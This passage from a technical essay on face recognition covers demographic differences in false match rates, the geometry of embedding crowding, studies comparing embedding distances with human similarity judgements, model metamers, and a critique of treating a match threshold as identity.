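| Country of birth | Measured FMR |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

A man born in Ghana is about 15 times as likely as a man born in Poland to match a stranger of his own age and origin. Men from Ghana also matched men from Haiti about once in 4,600 comparisons, more often than Polish men matched each other. Men from Ghana matched men from Poland at most about once in a million comparisons.

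False match rates also vary with age and sex. For a second algorithm with the same nominal FMR, the presentation compares people born in China, India, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Poland. In every country and every age group, two women falsely matched more often than two men. Women over 65 had the highest rates, between 1 in 5,100 and 1 in 150 depending on the country, compared with between 1 in 76,000 and 1 in 3,500 for men aged 20 to 35.

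These are only two of many algorithms, but the pattern is common. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, NIST's tests often show false positive rates over 100 times higher for the worst-served group than for the best-served one, while absolute differences in performance are often below 1%. Both descriptions fit the second algorithm. Its rates of 1 in 76,000 and 1 in 150 differ by less than one percentage point, but at the higher rate, someone who steals a phone would be about 500 times as likely to unlock it with his or her own face.

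### How crowding raises the rate

Every user's acceptance region is a cap of the same size on the sphere, so a template that lies where the sphere is crowded has more strangers' feature vectors inside its cap.

Even slight crowding of a group's embeddings can raise its FMR about twentyfold. If the similarities between strangers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.075, which roughly reproduces the thresholds of the open networks described earlier, a threshold of 0.30 is four standard deviations above the mean and the FMR is 1 in 32,000. If the embeddings of one group all lean slightly towards a common direction, so that their average similarity is 0.06 with the same spread, the threshold is only 3.2 standard deviations above the mean and the FMR is 1 in 1,500. Each embedding is still 76 degrees from the common direction, but the increase is about the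 same as the difference between the nominal rate and the rate for men from Ghana.

An average over everybody wouldn't show dense groups of similar vectors. In *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) measured the distances between different people in LFW. For four networks that use cosine similarity, the average similarity was below 0.01, so the vectors of two different people are on average almost at right angles. Dense groups can still exist in such a population, and a master face is designed to exploit them.

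### Attributes between people and within one person

Leroy and colleagues studied what determines how the embeddings are arranged, given that the loss uses only identity labels. They looked at how different people are arranged around the sphere and, at a smaller scale, how one person's photographs are arranged.

For the larger scale, they used photographs of 1,965 celebrities with labels for 40 attributes, such as "male", "bald" and "smiling". They kept at most one picture per person for each value of an attribute. They then compared the distances between people who share the value with the distances between people who don't, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

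D = max over d of | F_same(d) − F_different(d) |

where F(d) is the share of pairs no farther apart than d. If an attribute has no effect on the arrangement, D should be close to 0. If people who share it are always closer than people who don't, D is 1. Most attributes had a statistically significant effect on the distances. None formed clusters as separate as those of individual people.

The researchers also measured how much each attribute varies among one person's pictures. Smiling changes often, for example, while baldness seldom does. Across five networks, the correlation between this variation and D was between −0.57 and −0.66. The attributes that most strongly affect how the networks arrange people therefore tend to be lasting ones. Training should produce this pattern, because lasting attributes help to sort photographs by person. It also brings strangers who share those attributes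 closer together, which is consistent with the evidence from generated faces for attribute subspheres.

For the smaller scale, the researchers needed pictures of one person that differed in a single respect. They generated more than 120,000 images, varying age, head angle, hair colour, lighting and expression with a face generator and three image properties, such as brightness, with ordinary editing. For each image, they recorded the direction in which the embedding moves when the attribute changes slightly. Call this direction u(v), a vector of length one. Their measure is

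E = average of 1 − u(v)·u(v′)

over pairs of nearby embeddings v and v′ of the same person. If a change of head angle always moves the embeddings the same way, E is 0. If the directions are unrelated, E is about 1, which the researchers take as a sign that the network has learned to ignore the attribute.

FaceNet, ArcFace and AdaFace were least affected by contrast and lighting, and most affected by head angle and age. To test the measure E, the researchers trained ArcFace and AdaFace further on synthetic people whose pictures differed in only one attribute. For both networks, E for a given attribute rose most after training on that attribute, so E responds to what a network learns.

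However, E doesn't measure how far the embedding moves, so a low value for head angle doesn't show that turning the head moves a user's embedding outside the acceptance region. A low value could help explain why Grother finds more false matches when heads turn, if different people's embeddings move in the same direction, but the experiment compared directions only between pictures of the same person.

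### Anatomy, cameras and training data

NIST considers anatomical similarity the main cause of false matches, even in pristine pictures. This explains well why two men from Ghana match more often than a man from Ghana and a man from Poland, but less well why they match more often than two men from Poland. Faces may vary less within some populations, but a network trained on few Ghanaian faces would produce the same pattern, because it would have learned less about how to tell them apart.

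Balancing the training data by skin tone doesn't remove the differences between groups. Sarridis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fair Face Verification*, trained an ArcFace network on 1.3 million photographs split roughly equally among four skin tones. At an FMR of 1 in 100, it accepted 91.4% of genuine pairs for the group labelled Caucasian, 88.5% for Indian, 82.1% for Asian and 80.1% for African. Among the Asian faces, it accepted 86.2% of men's genuine pairs and 74.5% of women's. They didn't train an unbalanced version for comparison, so balancing may still have reduced the differences. Data balanced by skin tone may also be unbalanced by sex, age or face shape.

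Deng and colleagues note that a poorly calibrated camera can also make some people harder to recognise, because light interacts differently with different skin. If the camera underexposes dark skin, the pictures lose detail and their feature vectors may move towards the cluster of unrecognisable faces. But poor calibration can't be the main cause of the false matches that NIST finds in high-quality portraits.

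Sarridis and colleagues report that some researchers propose a separate threshold for each group. This equalises the FMR, but a crowded group then needs a stricter threshold, which rejects more of its genuine users. The rates above seem to show this, since the researchers appear to have set the threshold separately for each group. The service would also have to decide which group each user belongs to.

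A stricter threshold for everyone avoids that decision. In the normal distribution example, a threshold of about 0.36 lowers the general false match rate to 1 in a million and the crowded group's rate to 1 in 26,000. With good photographs, the leading algorithms can use a stricter threshold and still reject few genuine people. At an unattended kiosk, where many genuine travellers already fail at a looser setting, it would reject a much larger share.

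## How embedding distance compares with human judgements of faces

Most of the experiments described so far had no human raters. Sarda judged her generated faces herself, and Kim and colleagues relied on classifiers. Other researchers have asked people how alike two faces look and compared the answers with distances inside neural networks. The networks usually agree with people more often than chance, but less often than people agree with each other.

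### Ranking pairs of faces

In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) tested which training task makes a network's distances follow human judgements most closely. The 864 online participants saw six pairs of faces at a time and dragged each pair up or down the screen to show how different its two faces looked, with "same person" marked at the bottom. Each participant arranged 12 of these sets, each set twice.

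The researchers also ranked the pairs by the distance between the two faces inside a network. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. For six pairs this comes to 1 − Σd²/35. A network that swaps two neighbouring pairs but otherwise agrees with the person scores 0.94, and one that reverses the whole order scores −1. People disagree with each other, so no single ranking can score 1 with all of them. The researchers therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the best average score possible given that disagreement.

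All six networks used the VGG-16 architecture and differed only in their training. Two learned to identify people, one from real photographs and one from computer-rendered faces. Two autoencoders learned to compress faces into 500 numbers and redraw them, one from each kind of image. An inverse-rendering network learned to recover the settings a computer had used to render a face, such as shape, texture, pose and lighting. The sixth learned to classify photographs of everyday objects.

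Such networks are hard to tell apart using randomly chosen faces, because two faces that differ in shape usually differ in colour and texture too. Guo and colleagues therefore also optimised pairs of faces to make the networks disagree, and called these pairs controversial. The table gives each network's shortfall from the noise ceiling on rendered faces, so lower is better. The numbers are on Fisher's scale, artanh ρ, where a correlation of 0.60 is 0.14 from a correlation of 0.50 and 0.69 from a correlation of 0.

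| Training task | Frontal, random | Frontal, controversial | Heads turned, random | Heads turned, controversial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify real people | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Identify rendered people | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Redraw real photographs | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Redraw rendered faces | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Inverse rendering | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
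| Sort everyday objects | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Of the six networks, the one trained to identify real people is most like a verification network. When the two heads in a pair pointed 45 degrees apart, it ranked last in agreement with human judgements on random pairs and second to last on controversial ones. On realistic faces from StyleGAN3, however, it ranked first on random pairs, and on controversial pairs it and the object network beat the other four.

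Across all conditions combined, three networks matched human judgements better than the rest: those trained on inverse rendering, on identifying real people and on classifying objects. The three did not differ significantly from one another. Training on identity labels therefore seems to bring a network's distances closer to human judgements, at least for realistic faces. But training on labels for everyday objects, which carry no information about identity, works about as well overall.

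High accuracy at identifying people doesn't guarantee that a network's distances between faces will match human judgements. The network trained on rendered people identified 99.95% of its validation images correctly, while the one trained on real people identified 95.7% of photographs correctly. Yet the network trained on real people better predicted human judgements of controversial pairs of frontal rendered faces, even though the other network had trained on that kind of image.

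These results apply to verification only indirectly. A verification system compares the output of the last layer, whereas Guo and colleagues used whichever layer best predicted the judgements of other participants. For frontal rendered faces, that was usually a layer near the middle. None of the networks was trained with a margin loss such as ArcFace's. Every pair in a set had the same two head positions, so the rankings don't show how much a person's embedding changes when they turn their head.

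### Measures trained on human comparisons

Verification training separates the feature vectors of different people whether or not they look alike, so researchers who need to know how different two people look have trained measures on human judgements.

In *PerFace*, Kumagai, Wöhler and colleagues (2025) wanted to anonymise photographs by swapping in another person's face, and needed to check that the result no longer looked like the original person. They made triplets of pictures by swapping three different faces into the same target photograph, so all three had the same hairstyle and skin tone. With 80 targets and 80 sets of three faces, this gave 6,400 triplets. At least three of 18 raters judged each triplet, choosing which of two pictures looked more like the third. The researchers then fine-tuned an ArcFace network so that its cosine similarities followed the majority's choices.

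*AlignFace* used 480 triplets based on photographs of 120 people. Each triplet combined an original photograph with two edited versions of it, in which software had changed between 3 and 15 attributes, such as eye size or jaw width. The 78 raters chose the version that looked more like the original.

The next table gives the share of test triplets on which each measure agreed with the raters. Guessing would score 50%.

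| Measure | PerFace triplets | AlignFace triplets |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 71.5% | 70% |
| CosFace | not tested | 72% |
| ArcFace | 70.1% | 75% |
| VGG Face | 75.0% | not tested |
| Measure trained on human comparisons | 91.7% | 87% |

PerFace scored 22 percentage points higher than ArcFace, the network it started from. In one published example, ArcFace hardly distinguished the two pairs, giving a similarity of 0.287 to the pair that people found more alike and 0.273 to the other. PerFace gave them 0.339 and −0.006. ArcFace might do better on ordinary photographs, since it wasn't trained on face-swapped pictures. PerFace's lead was 17 points (86.2% against 69.0%) when neither the target faces nor the swapped-in faces had appeared in its training data.

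AlignFace beat ArcFace by 12 points, but it builds on a different network, FLIP. FLIP was trained to connect face pictures with text, and it already scored 79% without any training on the human comparisons. FaceNet did no better than SSIM, a simple formula that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures.

The size of AlignFace's lead is also uncertain. The paper's appendix gives the differences between measures to six decimal places, and these match exactly if AlignFace was right on 53 of 61 triplets and ArcFace on 57 of 76, or on multiples of those numbers. If those are the actual counts, the two measures were tested on different sets of triplets, and the margin of error on the 12-point lead is about 13 points, though the paper reports the lead as statistically significant. Versions of AlignFace trained on one collection of photographs scored 81.3% on another, the same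 as when they were trained and tested on the same collection, so the measure doesn't seem to depend on particular faces.

Both studies tested the measures only on triplets where people mostly agreed. Kumagai and colleagues kept test triplets on which all three raters made the same choice. Some of those may still have had no clear answer, because three people who guess will agree a quarter of the time. *AlignFace* left out triplets on which between 30% and 70% of raters chose the same picture. The high scores therefore don't show how well the measures work on triplets where people are closely divided.

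The agreement between raters gives a rough standard for judging the scores. For AlignFace's raters, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.604. If they chose each option about equally often, any two of them agreed on about 80% of triplets. Suppose each triplet has a consensus answer and every rater gives it with probability p. Then

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.80

and p is about 0.89. By this estimate, AlignFace's 87% is about as good as a single rater, while ArcFace's 75% is clearly worse. The comparison is approximate because the kappa may include triplets that the test left out.

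*Geometry matters* (2025) draws on many more judgements. In an online experiment, 2,710 people chose the odd one out of three faces, 194,261 times in total. Software had reconstructed the faces in 3D from portraits. To predict the choices, the researchers froze most of the VGG-Face network and trained only new layers on top. This approach assumes that the features a network learns for identification contain much of what people use to compare faces, even if the plain distance between embeddings weights those features wrongly. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which head position and camera settings explained little of people's choices in this kind of task.

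### Different pictures, same response

Similarity ratings depend on which pictures the researchers happen to show. Another approach starts from a network's response and searches for other pictures that produce it. Two different pictures that produce the same response in a model or an observer are called metamers. To make one for a network, researchers usually start from noise and change it in small steps to minimise

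‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

where x is the reference image, x′ is the new image and f is the response of a chosen layer. They then ask people what x′ shows. If people can't recognise it, the network has excess invariance, meaning that it ignores differences that matter to people. Adversarial examples show the opposite problem, in which a network responds to differences that people ignore.

Feather and colleagues (2023) ran such tests on networks that recognise objects and sounds, not faces. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises their results. People could recognise some metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people identified them little better than by guessing. People's recognition also fell sharply for deep-layer metamers of two networks trained to recognise 793 spoken words. Feather and colleagues tried several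 changes, including training on pictures with altered textures and filtering out fine detail. Adversarial training helped most, but no change closed the gap between people and the networks.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, looked for pictures that are metamers for several object-recognition networks at once. Their search ran for 40,000 steps, switching to the next network every ten steps. They then tested the pictures on other networks, around 25 in most tests. On average, these networks recognised 42% of the metamers from late layers, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. Groups of convolutional networks produced recognisable pictures, while groups of transformers with adversarial training produced pictures that looked natural but that other networks often failed to recognise.

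No human raters took part in that study. Lukas and colleagues rely on the earlier finding that people tend to recognise the same metamers as other networks do. People would therefore probably also find the shared metamers easier to recognise.

Sharing probably helps because a network ignores some differences for good reasons and others through accidents of its design and training. A picture that matches the original under several networks can't differ from it in ways that only one of them ignores. The improvement depends on whether the networks' combined constraints cover the features that people see, and the number of constraints alone wouldn't explain it. Four face embeddings of 512 numbers, each scaled to length one, would restrict an aligned crop in at most 2,044 of its 37,632 dimensions, leaving plenty of room for pictures that look different.

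Tests on face networks have not gone as far, and none of those described here measures how often people take a verification network's metamer for the original person. Guo and colleagues made metamers for their inverse-rendering network, but they searched only among images that StyleGAN3 can generate, so that the results would look like faces. They used these images to choose a search method and report no human ratings of them. Template inversion also produces approximate metamers, but the studies described earlier didn't show them to human raters either.

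The results for objects can't replace such a measurement. A network that sorts objects can discard almost everything that distinguishes one dog from another, but a face network has to keep what distinguishes one person from another, so it may discard less of what people notice. However, a verification system will accept much more than exact metamers, because any picture in the acceptance region matches.

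*MAME* (2025) presents a method that searches directly for human metamers. It generates new images during the experiment based on a participant's answers, and so maps the changes that the participant can't detect. For faces, researchers could instead ask whether two pictures show the same person, and then compare the pairs that people judge to be the same person with the pairs that a network matches.

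### Whether a face measure should follow human perception

Researchers disagree about whether a gap between embedding distance and human judgement is a fault. Kumagai and colleagues treat human perception as the target, as does *AlignFace*. The case for doing so is strongest where people will act on what they see in the pictures. For example, a network may place an anonymised photograph far from the original even though the person's friends still recognise her. Dating profiles are another example, since users judge them by eye.

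However, AlignFace's raters weighted attributes differently depending on whether a face belonged to their own ethnic group. Hair length accounted for 20% of the total weight for faces from their own group and 7% for other faces, while skin texture accounted for 2% and 8%. A verification system shouldn't copy these judgements, because one that relied on hair length as much as these raters did could lock out a user who had just had a haircut.

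People also make many mistakes when they match unfamiliar faces, which is the main argument for making verification depend on who is pictured rather than on how they look. In *Variability in photos of the same face*, Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) gave British viewers 40 photographs of two Dutch celebrities to sort into one pile per person. The typical British viewer made seven or eight piles, while Dutch viewers who knew the celebrities mostly made two. People who don't know a face can therefore be poor judges of whether two pictures show the same person.

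In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. This error rate is far above the false match rates (FMRs) at which NIST tests algorithms. The pictures and tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but training a border gate to reproduce human judgements could easily make the gate less accurate.

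Researchers can measure whose embedding a generated face matches, or ask people whom it seems to show, but they can't check either result against a true identity, because no one was photographed. A network could classify every pair of real photographs correctly and still accept a generated face that no observer would take for the user. Human error rates on real photographs therefore don't justify dismissing human judgements of generated faces.

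Both positions assume that the right distance measure can stand in for identity. In *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, da Hora (2026) argues that identity can't be reduced to distance. People recognise each other through context, memory and relationships. A face recognition system replaces the question "Are these the same person?" with "Are these points close enough?", and for a given threshold the answer leaves no room for context or negotiation. The institution that chooses the threshold decides how much deviation to tolerate. On this view, equal error rates for every group wouldn't solve the problem, because people would still have to fit a standard geometry before the institution recognised them.

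According to the paper, police in the United States have wrongfully arrested at least eight people after false matches, all of them Black. One of them, Robert Williams, spent 30 hours in detention. When he denied being the man in a surveillance picture, an officer told him the computer had identified him. These cases show how much weight officials can give a match, but they don't show that distance can never be good evidence of identity. Someone who wants face recognition to track who a person is would also count every one of these matches as an error.

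Geometry does support one part of da Hora's argument. With a distance threshold, image A can match B and B can match C without A matching C. If A and B show the same person, and B and C do too, then A and C must as well, so a match can only be evidence of identity. The same is true of signatures, and error rates help to show how much weight such evidence deserves.

Da Hora's figure of about 4,000 to 1 for the compression from aligned face to embedding is less convincing. An aligned crop has 37,632 colour values and an embedding has 512 numbers, a ratio of about 74 to 1. The larger figure fits the reduction from a whole surveillance image, which has about two million values. Neither ratio shows how much of the lost information concerned identity.

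Supporters of face recognition point out that it has helped to find missing children and identify violent criminals. Da Hora accepts that such cases are real, but objects that they are used to justify a permanent system that processes everyone, run by institutions that the people under surveillance can't hold to account. The paper calls for abolishing face embeddings as a basis for rights and access. Its proposed alternatives include digital credentials that people hold themselves and identity checks in which community members vouch for each other.

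Better embeddings can't settle this disagreement, because da Hora objects to the authority of a match even when it is correct. The objection also applies to measures trained on human judgements, since they too turn two faces into a single number. It would be more relevant to know what happens to people who contest a match, and how often the alternatives admit the wrong person or turn away the right one.
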